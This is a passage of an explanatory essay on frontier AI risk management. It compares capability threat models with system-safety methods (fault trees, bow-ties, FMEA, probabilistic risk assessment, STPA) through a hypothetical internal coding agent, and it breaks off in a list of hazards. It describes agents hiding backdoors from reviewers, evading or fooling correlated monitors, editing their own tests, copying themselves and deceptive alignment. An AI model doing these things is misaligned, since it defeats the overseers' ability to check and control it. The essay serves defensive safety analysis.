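# Combining capability threat models with system-level safety analysis for frontier AI

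## Two ways of analysing the risks of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who study how such a model could cause serious harm tend to start from either what it can do or the setting in which it works. The companies that build the models mostly take the first approach. They use capability threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, either because someone misuses them or because the model acts against its developer's intentions. Safety engineers and many social researchers take the second approach and use system-level safety analysis, which traces how harm can arise from interactions among the model, people, procedures, infrastructure and surroundings.

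At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. The promise, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), allowed them to base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies have mostly used capabilities. Companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, therefore tend to rely on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

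### Capability threat models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the method in detail. The analyst begins with an actor, such as a criminal group with a clear motive and modest skills, and identifies an ability that the group lacks and a model could supply, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The analyst then traces a pathway from the ability to a harm (the group finds a flaw in a power company's software, writes code to exploit it and cuts off supply) and estimates the damage. The developer uses this pathway to derive a capability threshold, the point at which access to the model would make severe harm significantly easier than existing tools do. The developer then tests how close the model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests,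 monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run it elsewhere.

The same chain applies when the actor is a misaligned model rather than a human. Shah and colleagues define such a model as one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They propose limiting its access and monitoring its actions closely, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

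"Threat modelling" can be misleading. In computer security it means looking for threats to a system, but in frontier AI, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it sometimes means looking for threats the system poses to others.

Much depends on tests that use stand-ins for the real harm, because no developer can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon. Evaluators instead set multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen, give the model pieces of the task, or run uplift trials, which measure how much using an AI system increases a person's or group's chance of success. A low score supports the argument that the model could not do the harm even if someone tried, and a developer relying on that argument adds no special safeguards. The score therefore has to reflect what a determined user could get out of the model, which takes work to establish. Shah and colleagues cite a case where researchers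 raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. They also concede that thresholds can be vague. If a threshold is defined as "meaningfully" increasing an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means before anyone can write a test for it.

### System-level safety analysis

System safety developed around aircraft, medical devices and other machines that software partly controls. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, defines it as "the management of hazards: their identification, evaluation, elimination, and control" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). In this tradition, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, and a loss is an outcome unacceptable to those responsible for the system or affected by it.

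*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. The central idea is that safety is an emergent property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions, so inspecting one part cannot establish it. This is why Leveson claims that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the two decades before her 2012 book to flawed requirements, which the programs met, rather than to coding errors.

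On 7 May 2016, for example, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, in a fatal crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path and was not designed to. It also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. On that account, both features of the design contributed to the crash without the automation breaking down.

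To find such combinations in advance, an analyst defines the system broadly enough to include users and managers, lists the states it should never enter, and turns each into a constraint. Whatever enforces a constraint, whether an operator, a program or a regulator, needs a clear goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Leveson's procedure for this work is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysis can also become outdated as the system changes. Jens Rasmussen, another founder of the field, observed that systems drift toward higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates.

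Safety culture is the set of shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organization notice, report and act on danger. A company may own every monitoring tool it needs and still have a poor safety culture if nobody looks at their output.

A societal impact assessment is a study of a system's effects on groups, institutions and rights, beyond its immediate users. One engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe lists pedestrians, taxi unions, urban planners and disability advocates among those to consider for a self-driving car.

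### Early work

Raji and Dobbe (2024) made an early case for this wider view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper whose online version is dated 2024. They compared real failures with a well-known 2016 list of AI safety problems, which sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB passage that Dobbe later quoted lists the company's failings among the contributing factors, behind the driver's own role, and attributes those failings to the culture.

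Their medical example is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system was trained on guidelines and journal articles. The programme closed without any physician being confident enough to use the system on actual patients.

Dobbe's chapter followed in January 2022. In June of that year Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carried hazard analysis over to existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They start from a notional equation:

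Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common a risk source is, and the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. The formula then divides by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a strong AI system, that ability may be zero, in which case the risk has no upper limit. The list of things that can go wrong has three levels: the AI system itself, the organization that operates it, and society. The organizational level includes theft of the model and alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many warnings that they ignore them.

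The 2022 papers differ on whether to measure safety with probabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting "nines of reliability", k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so that 99.99% gives four nines. Dobbe, following Leveson, doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand safety. The two positions are closer if the nines measure the reliability of the whole system, not just the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to intend this, since they too call safety an emergent property.

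### The stages of risk management

Both kinds of analysis fit into the sequence of work that risk managers in other industries commonly follow. Ziosi and colleagues divide this sequence into five stages.

| Stage | The work | Where capability analysis enters | Where system analysis enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Set the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk | Choosing capability thresholds | Drawing the system's boundary and naming the losses to prevent |
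| Identification | Find risk sources, possible events and their consequences | Listing dangerous abilities and who might use them | Listing hazards, including those that come from permissions, procedures and habits |
| Analysis | Work out how likely and how severe the harm is | Testing the model; uplift trials | Studying who can see a problem, who can step in, and how often they do |
| Evaluation | Compare the results with the criteria and decide | Comparing test results with the threshold | Checking that something enforces each constraint |
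| Mitigation | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable | Refusal training, access limits, security | Changing workflows, permissions and incentives |

In older industries, the criteria set at the planning stage refer to harm directly. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a proxy that isn't tied to any such rate, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that it often leaves out the context that determines whether a capability leads to harm. They find a similar emphasis on capabilities at the identification stage, where many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and pay less systematic attention to the tools and access models have in use.

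The established standards also have weaknesses. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared them with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The standards were systematic but abstract, their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and the main international body reviews its standards only every five years. The companies often did not define risk or explain their choice of thresholds. The memo recommends combining the standards with the companies' frameworks.

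### A coding agent with write access

In a hypothetical example of the difference, a software company gives an AI coding agent write access to its code. The agent can edit files, run tests and submit changes, and engineers review each change before it reaches customers.

From a capability test the company would learn:

- how often the agent can find and exploit a security flaw in practice software;
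- whether it can hide a backdoor, a secret way into the program, from a skilled reviewer;
- how long a task it can finish without help;
- how much these results improve with better tools or more computing time, and whether any of them reaches a capability threshold.

From a study of reviewers, alerts and permissions it would learn:

- how many changes each engineer reviews in a day, and how many minutes each one gets;
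- what share of security alerts staff dismiss unread;
- whether the agent has more access than its tasks require, and whether it can edit the tests that check its own work;
- whether one account can both submit and approve a change;
- who can cut off the agent's access at night, and how quickly.

Suppose the agent scores far below every threshold. An engineer asks it to tidy some old code, and it removes a check that looks redundant but keeps customers' records apart. The tests pass because none of them covers that check. A reviewer who has already been through forty changes that afternoon approves it. An alert goes to a channel that the security team muted months ago after a run of false alarms, and the records leak. The agent had no dangerous ability and no bad intent, so its low scores were accurate but irrelevant to the leak.

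Now suppose the company fixes all of this and then switches to a new model that can write backdoors no human reviewer would spot. The study of reviewers would still look reassuring because it used the old agent. Only a test of the new model would show that review no longer protects against backdoors.

### The case for each starting point

Shah and colleagues accept that developers of most technologies can release a product in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. They argue that waiting for the first instance is unacceptable when a harm could be large enough to damage humanity as a whole. As a precedent, they cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by calculation. Capability thresholds let a developer act in advance, by forecasting when a model will reach one and preparing safeguards before it does.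 This works only if someone identifies the pathway to harm in time and the model's capabilities do not jump past the threshold between tests. Shah and colleagues state the absence of large jumps as an assumption.

They also leave aside two kinds of risk: mistakes, in which a model causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems. They argue that mistakes seldom cause severe harm when ordinary safety engineering is in place, and that structural risks need new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply. Both points are reasonable for a company deciding where to put its effort, but the first depends on somebody actually doing the safety engineering. Raman and colleagues also object that sorting risks by capability leaves out slow damage such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic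 norms.

The argument for starting from the system is that this reveals causes that no test of a model can. For example, no score for Uber's driving software could have shown that managers were not checking on their drivers. The evidence for this argument is solid but comes from a different kind of event. The car crashes killed one person each, and Shah and colleagues explicitly place a self-driving crash below their threshold for severe harm. It is less certain that the same methods can be used to predict an unprecedented catastrophe, and Dobbe himself calls it naive to think that they transfer easily to AI.

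Neither approach can replace the other, and since 2022 researchers, companies and regulators have tried to combine them in quite different ways. Every attempt raises the questions of what people combined and what each part revealed that the other did not.

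## Fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and FMEA applied to frontier AI

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft have standard methods for working out how small failures combine into an accident. Of these, fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) recur in writing on AI risk. Each can include a model's abilities alongside the people and procedures around it, so these methods are a natural place to try combining capability threat models with system-level safety analysis. Few people have done so yet, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established risk-analysis methods on frontier AI as comparatively limited.

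The methods are easiest to compare on a single event. In this example, the software company's AI coding agent, which has write access to the company's code, writes a harmful change that reaches production, the live version that customers use. All numbers in the example are invented.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst connects causes with gates. An AND gate means that everything below it has to happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing below it is enough. If the events are independent, so that one happening makes another neither more nor less likely, their probabilities combine like this:

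AND: P = p₁ × p₂

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

For small probabilities, the OR result is close to the plain sum.

In the example, the top event happens if the agent writes a harmful change AND the change gets past the company's checks. The agent might write one by mistake (8 in 10,000 changes), because an outsider has hidden instructions in a file it reads (1 in 10,000), or deliberately, because the model is misaligned (1 in 10,000). An OR gate combines these, so about 1 change in 1,000 is harmful.

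A harmful change gets past the checks if an automated monitor AND a human reviewer both miss it, OR if it goes through an emergency route that skips them. If each check misses 10% of harmful changes and the two are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If 0.5% of changes take the emergency route, about 1.5% of harmful changes get through. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the top event has a probability of 0.001 × 0.015 per change, or 15 in a million. A company that accepts 10,000 of the agent's changes a month should expect one harmful change in production roughly every seven months.

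The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events enough to cause the top event. A mistake plus the emergency route is one such set, while a mistake that goes through the checks causes the top event only if two further failures occur. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest using these sets to decide what to quantify and fix first. Here, the emergency route carries one change in 200 but accounts for a third of the harmful changes that get through.

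An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event through a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the monitor catch the change? If not, did the reviewer? If not, did anyone notice before most customers received it? Nuclear analysts combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to map the sequence of an accident and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system is to fail. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can write convincing phishing schemes. The questions are whether criminals adapt it for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and whether the attacks compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

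The company probably measured the 10% miss rates on ordinary mistakes, and they would not hold for a model that can hide backdoors from reviewers. If the two checks together missed 60% of deliberate backdoors, these would make up about four-fifths of the harmful changes that reach production, despite being only a tenth of all harmful changes. The miss rate for deliberate backdoors would therefore be the most important number in the tree. It would come from testing the model, but it would mean little without the rest of the tree. Touzet and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they call capability scores inputs to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

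### Checks that fail together

The 1% figure for both checks missing a harmful change depends on their being independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause that defeats both at once. The shared cause then accounts for 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of harmful changes. Each check also misses 8% for reasons of its own, and these coincide in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64% of cases. Together the checks miss about 2.6%:

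0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0264

With the emergency route included, the company should now expect a harmful change in production about every three months. The error from assuming independence also grows as the checks improve:

| Each check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% |

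In the last row, the true figure is about twenty times the naive one. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much. A third check that also misses 10% would cut the joint miss rate to 0.1% if all three were independent, but if the shared cause defeats all three, the rate only falls from 2.6% to about 2.1%.

Two AI monitors built on the same model have an obvious shared cause of failure, since a disguise that fools one is likely to fool the other. A monitor built on the same model as the agent could also share the agent's blind spots. Human review may be less separate from automated review than it looks, because people who see only what automated review passes on will miss whatever it missed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) assumes a monitoring arrangement, based on public material from AI companies, in which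 software flags, filters and summarises suspicious activity before people examine a minority of cases in depth.

An adversary also creates dependence over time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector. Treating each attack as a separate draw from the same distribution leaves out what attackers learn from their first hundred failures, and so understates the chance that they eventually succeed. For correlated risks, such as linked failures across several AI agents, Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, which are functions that describe how strongly risks are linked, separately from how likely each one is. They also discuss Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others.

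All of these techniques need an estimate of how strongly the checks' failures are linked, and Touzet and colleagues give no measured value for AI monitors. A company could estimate this for its own checks by planting known harmful changes and counting how often both checks miss the same change. The result would apply only to the kinds of change it planted.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree. The unwanted event sits in the middle, at the knot. Causes fan out to the left, and the analyst marks preventive barriers between each cause and the knot. Consequences fan out to the right, with the measures that would limit them. For the harmful code change, with the knot at the moment it reaches production, the two sides might look like this:

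| Cause | Preventive barriers | Consequence | Recovery measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes a mistake | Tests, human review | Customers' records leak | Release to a few customers first, then withdraw the change |
| An outsider plants instructions in a file | Limits on which files the agent reads | Attackers enter through a backdoor | Search the logs, replace passwords and keys |
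| A misaligned model hides a backdoor | Automated monitor, human review | The agent gains wider access | Cut off its account, recheck its earlier changes |

Any cause on the left can lead to any consequence on the right. A fuller version adds escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a barrier. For this company, they could include a muted alert channel or a night shift when nobody has the authority to cut off the agent.

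The right-hand side of a bow-tie diagram is its main advantage over a fault tree, which stops at the top event. It makes the company consider what it would do if its preventive barriers failed. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) applies the method to a model that copies itself during or just after training. The suggested causes include the model having access to extra hardware or persuading someone to provide it. Preventive barriers include cutting the machines off from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. One consequence is that staff can't be sure they have found every copy, so the recovery measures include software that searches for copies and an incident response plan.

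Koessler and Schuett also put access controls on both sides of this diagram. A model that talks an employee into granting access might therefore weaken both prevention and recovery, but the diagram has no line connecting the two. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that bow-ties leave out interactions among causes, consequences and controls, which makes them unsuitable for something like competition between companies. They add that a bow-tie often records existing knowledge without producing any new knowledge, and that a company should guard some finished diagrams closely because attackers could use them.

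### FMEA

FMEA starts from the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects. An extended version, FMECA, adds a ranking of how critical each failure is. Analysts commonly rank failures by scoring severity, occurrence and detectability, often from 1 to 10, and multiplying the scores to get a risk priority number. A higher detectability score means the problem is harder to notice, and a 10 means people would almost certainly miss it.

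Two lines of a worksheet for the coding agent might read:

| Part | How it fails | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated monitor | Misses a hidden backdoor | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| Test suite | Misses a rounding error in invoices | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |

By this calculation the company should fix the invoices first. But the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step on the severity and occurrence scales stands for a tenfold increase. The backdoor is then 100,000 times as severe as the rounding error and 10,000 times as rare, so its expected harm is ten times as great. It is also harder to detect, so the company should fix it first.

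Koessler and Schuett give a related warning about risk matrices, which plot likelihood against consequence. The steps on the scales may differ in size, so two risks in the lowest priority category do not necessarily add up to one in the category above. For catastrophic risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest a matrix that gives more weight to consequence than to likelihood.

Touzet and colleagues give an example in which the part is the training process that teaches a model to behave as people want. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which training rewards the model for tricking its human reviewers and it later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that the failure is extremely critical. Scores of 10, 2 and 10 would fit those ratings, but their product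 is only 200 out of a possible 1,000. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on giving severity more weight than multiplication does.

The FMEA worksheet is more useful if the company ignores the final column. Going through the parts one by one forces someone to ask how each could fail and who would notice. But the worksheet gives each part a separate line, so a single cause that disables the monitor and misleads the reviewer appears as two unrelated entries.

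### Advice to AI companies

Koessler and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed more than 100 techniques from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts make anonymous forecasts, read each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts. They also recommended bow-tie diagrams, but said all ten techniques were insufficient without tests for dangerous capabilities.

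Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees, event trees and FMEA, which they regarded as traditional methods for hardware reliability and possibly too simplistic for catastrophes with many interacting causes. This is somewhat inconsistent with their recommendation of bow-tie diagrams, which contain both fault trees and event trees. They acknowledge the overlap and justify the choice by pointing to the bow-tie's focus on controls.

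Koessler and Schuett also named circumstances in which companies should reconsider the techniques that the two had left out. Companies should reconsider hardware-reliability methods if, for example, they use one AI system to keep another, dangerous one in check. They should reconsider methods that help people do routine tasks reliably if employees have to oversee a dangerous AI system. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett saw no routine task at these companies that could lead to catastrophe if someone did it badly. By 2026, Carlucci and colleagues were assuming automated monitoring of internal agents and human review of their code as a baseline. This is the arrangement that Koessler and Schuett had in mind, though it is debatable whether today's agents are dangerous enough to meet the conditions. Koessler and Schuett's objection about complexity still applies.

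Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, are more favourable to the older methods. They want developers to build detailed scenarios with trees and similar tools and estimate the likelihood and harm of each step, as a single process. They also examined how five other industries model risk and found that all of them combine fixed requirements with probabilities.

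| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break | Estimating the frequency of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Rating the likelihood and severity of accident scenarios |
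| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known software flaws by severity, largely ignoring the likelihood of an attack | Simulating attacks to estimate the expected yearly loss in money |
| Finance | Banks must pass regulators' tests against severe scenarios, such as a recession | Estimating the loss that a portfolio will exceed on, say, 5% of days |
| Submarines | Engineers must have verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Assessing new technology, such as the fire risk of lithium-ion batteries |

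The finding is solid for nuclear power and aviation but weakest for cybersecurity, where the fixed element is a severity score that guarantees nothing. In the first two industries, the requirement rules out defending a design on the grounds that a failure is unlikely. An aircraft that crashes after losing one engine is unacceptable even if engines rarely fail.

From this, Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs fixed guarantees too, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. The second claim goes beyond their evidence, since an aircraft that can survive the loss of one engine may still crash if it loses two. They concede that developers can't currently offer such guarantees for a model. Developers train models on data without designing the internal logic, nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose system, and models sometimes find ways around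 rules. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI.

For the coding agent, however, the company can already set fixed requirements on the surrounding system. It can deny the agent permission to release code and prevent any account from approving its own changes. These rules hold regardless of the model's goals, provided the software enforcing them has no flaw the agent can exploit. A capability test can help establish whether the agent could exploit such a flaw.

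### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents across a whole system. It gained prominence in the Apollo programme, and a 1975 study of American reactors was the first to apply it systematically to nuclear power, combining fault trees with event trees. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for general-purpose models and provides a workbook for using it.

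They explain why the nuclear version will not transfer unchanged. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the figures. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also find ways to fail that its designers did not foresee, and its behaviour changes when the developer retrains it. Tests give only a lower limit on what it can do. Their version runs roughly as follows:

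1. The assessors list the system's aspects under four headings: capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it acts) and the areas of life where harm could occur.
2. They take each aspect in turn, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from things the system does well as well as from its errors.
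3. They trace pathways from these aspects to harm, working both forwards and backwards, and consider how society might spread or amplify the damage.
4. They place each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and record the evidence, assumptions and uncertainties.
5. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card for whoever has to make the decision.

In the second step of the coding example, an assessor would hold the agent's skill fixed and imagine it with the widest permissions it could plausibly receive. This would reveal the risk of letting the agent edit the tests that check its own work. Holding the permissions fixed and imagining a more skilled agent would reveal the risk of the hidden backdoor. The procedure therefore covers both a weak agent with too much access and a strong agent in a well-run company.

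The bands are an answer to the lack of data. Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities are out of reach for events without precedent, and propose coarse ranges such as orders of magnitude. In Touzet and colleagues' account of the method, there are six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine of likelihood. The assessor estimates likelihood with a product of three terms:

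P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Each term after the first is conditional on the one before it, so the formula doesn't assume independence. Suppose assessors give a 50% chance that the agent can write a backdoor that would pass review, a 1% chance that someone or the model itself uses this ability against the company in a given year, and a 30% chance that serious harm follows. The chance of serious harm from such a backdoor is then 0.15% a year. The first term comes from testing the model, while the other two depend on who has access, what they want and how well the company responds. The formula fits accidents less well. If the agent deletes a check that looks redundant, there is no dangerous capability or misuse, so the assessors would need a different chain of events.

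Coarse bands also hide some of the error from shared causes. If each band covers a factor of ten, mistaking 2.6% for 1% may leave a scenario in the same band, but the twentyfold error for two checks that each miss 1% would move it by at least one band.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors doing such a broad assessment will examine each pathway less closely than a specialist would. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Touzet and colleagues praise the method for combining scenarios with estimates, which most other work on AI risk keeps separate. But an assessor still has to choose the bands, so the quality of the report card depends on the quality of those judgements.

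### Harm without a broken part

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees, bow-ties and FMEA for their study of a coding agent inside an AI company, but rejected all four. They argue that trees and bow-ties trace accidents to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, while FMEA looks at parts one at a time. Their concern is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt what AI systems do, and which could develop gradually through interactions among parts that have not failed. They also see no sound way to quantify it, because there is no established way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are immature.

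Part of this objection is too strong, because a fault tree can include events other than hardware failures. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues recount that analysts using fixed accident scenarios had struggled to predict such a sequence, and that the newer probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling it. Their fault tree for an AI-driven disinformation campaign has a branch in which human oversight fails to detect the fakes. An analyst of the coding agent could likewise include a missing test, an overworked reviewer and a muted alert channel, and add a dependence term for a deadline that makes everyone less careful at once.

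Event trees and bow-ties are limited by their need for a triggering event. A fault tree needs only a top event, which can be a state, such as "the company cannot undo the agent's changes within an hour". Carlucci and colleagues' own definition of loss of control has a similar form, since it refers to the time available to prevent serious harm.

The objection is stronger for harms that occur even when every check works. Suppose twenty changes each widen the agent's permissions slightly for a good reason, and reviewers correctly approve each one. The agent ends up with far more access than anyone would have granted in one step. An analyst could add "accumulated permissions exceed what the agent needs" to the fault tree, but only after thinking of it, and drawing gates does little to bring it to mind.

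Feedback is even harder to represent. Suppose the company improves its monitor, so that it misses 5% of harmful changes instead of 10%. Reviewers find fewer problems, start to trust the monitor and read less carefully, and their own miss rate rises from 10% to 25%. If the two checks share no other cause of failure, together they now miss 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%, compared with 1% before the improvement. An analyst with the new figures would calculate this correctly, but the branches of a fault tree never loop back, so the diagram cannot show that the better monitor made reviewers less careful. Regular updating, which Touzet and colleagues recommend, would reveal the change after it happened. To anticipate it, the analyst has to study what reviewers see and how they respond, which is closer to what STPA does. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow-tie and move on to STPA for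 more complex problems.

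## Three system-safety methods applied to an internal coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent working inside the company that built it. They asked whether people could still lose control of the agent if the company had reasonable safeguards. With STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), they treated AI companies' published safety frameworks as a system design and looked for missing parts. With STPA, they worked out how commands and feedback within that system could go wrong. With FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they studied how ordinary variation in how people and machines work could lead to a loss of control even if nothing broke.

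### The company and its safeguards

The company in the study is generic. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from Californian and European law, and from research on controlling untrusted models. They do not claim that any real company works exactly this way. They assumed that it has:

- security around the model's weights and other sensitive resources, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that several people must approve access, strong enough against criminals and unskilled insiders but not against foreign governments;
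- layered monitoring, from an AI monitor that reads the agent's sessions and written reasoning to a small team that examines a few of the flagged cases;
- human review of the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, and human approval of most commands outside an approved list;
- sandboxes for at least some agents, meaning closed-off environments that limit which networks and tools they can reach;
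- channels for employees to report worrying behaviour, staff who investigate the reports, and senior oversight.

OpenAI reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, that review takes about 30 minutes, and that its monitoring produced roughly 1,000 moderately severe alerts for further investigation in five months. Anthropic reported reviewing about thirty summaries a week. Both companies acknowledged gaps in their monitoring and known ways for a model to evade it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

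Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses: proprietary information, adherence to the company's own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. They considered loss of control the most specific to internal deployment, where an agent can edit the codebase, influence training and help with monitoring. They noted that earlier work applying STPA to a frontier threat model had concentrated on the loss of information. Their study counts ordinary bugs and security lapses only if they could contribute to a loss of control.

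All six are losses to the company. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while everyone else faces the spread of a dangerous technology. Carlucci and colleagues kept these two kinds of loss separate so that the analysis would stay specific enough to produce requirements. But a company could follow the same procedure carefully and still overlook harm to outsiders that causes the company no loss.

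### STECA: gaps in the published design

Fleming (2015) introduced STECA in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* as a way to find hazards before a detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap. The analyst starts from a concept of operations, a document describing how people intend to run a future system. Fleming demonstrated the method on a concept the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing.

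AI companies publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports, other company publications and law. For each task, they recorded who acts, on what, and how the actor learns the result. They marked a gap where the sources named nobody. The resulting model has 15 controllers (five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles) and 21 control relationships. They used it to identify about 50 places where the published design was incomplete or inconsistent.

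Companies describe their monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail. Most of the items in these areas concern whether the arrangements are sufficient, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for a fast agent. Companies publish much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the different controls. Four tasks have no named person or team responsible for them:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access;
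- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
- pausing or restricting the model, or sending its work elsewhere, if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, within 24 hours.

Companies explain that sandboxes, access controls, lists of approved commands and automated security tests restrict the agent, but they also don't say who writes the rules that these tools enforce. Code reviewers can't fill this gap because they judge one change at a time.

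Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in the authority over deployment. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found nobody named who can reduce its use. Their table does give the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment in general decisions about scaling, so the gap is limited to pulling back a model already in use. Companies name nobody who can do this, which would matter in an emergency, when staff may have minutes to find out who decides.

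The companies may have appointed such people without saying so. The STECA findings are therefore weak evidence of how safe the companies are, though they are good evidence of what outsiders can't verify. To address this, Carlucci and colleagues planned a second pass, in which the analyst checks each requirement against research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marks it as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes a request for disclosure.

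### STPA: a stop command that comes too late

STPA looks for accidents that can happen without any part breaking, as in the Tesla crash. After defining the losses, the analyst lists the hazards that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight:

- H-1: the AI has more permissions than its task requires.
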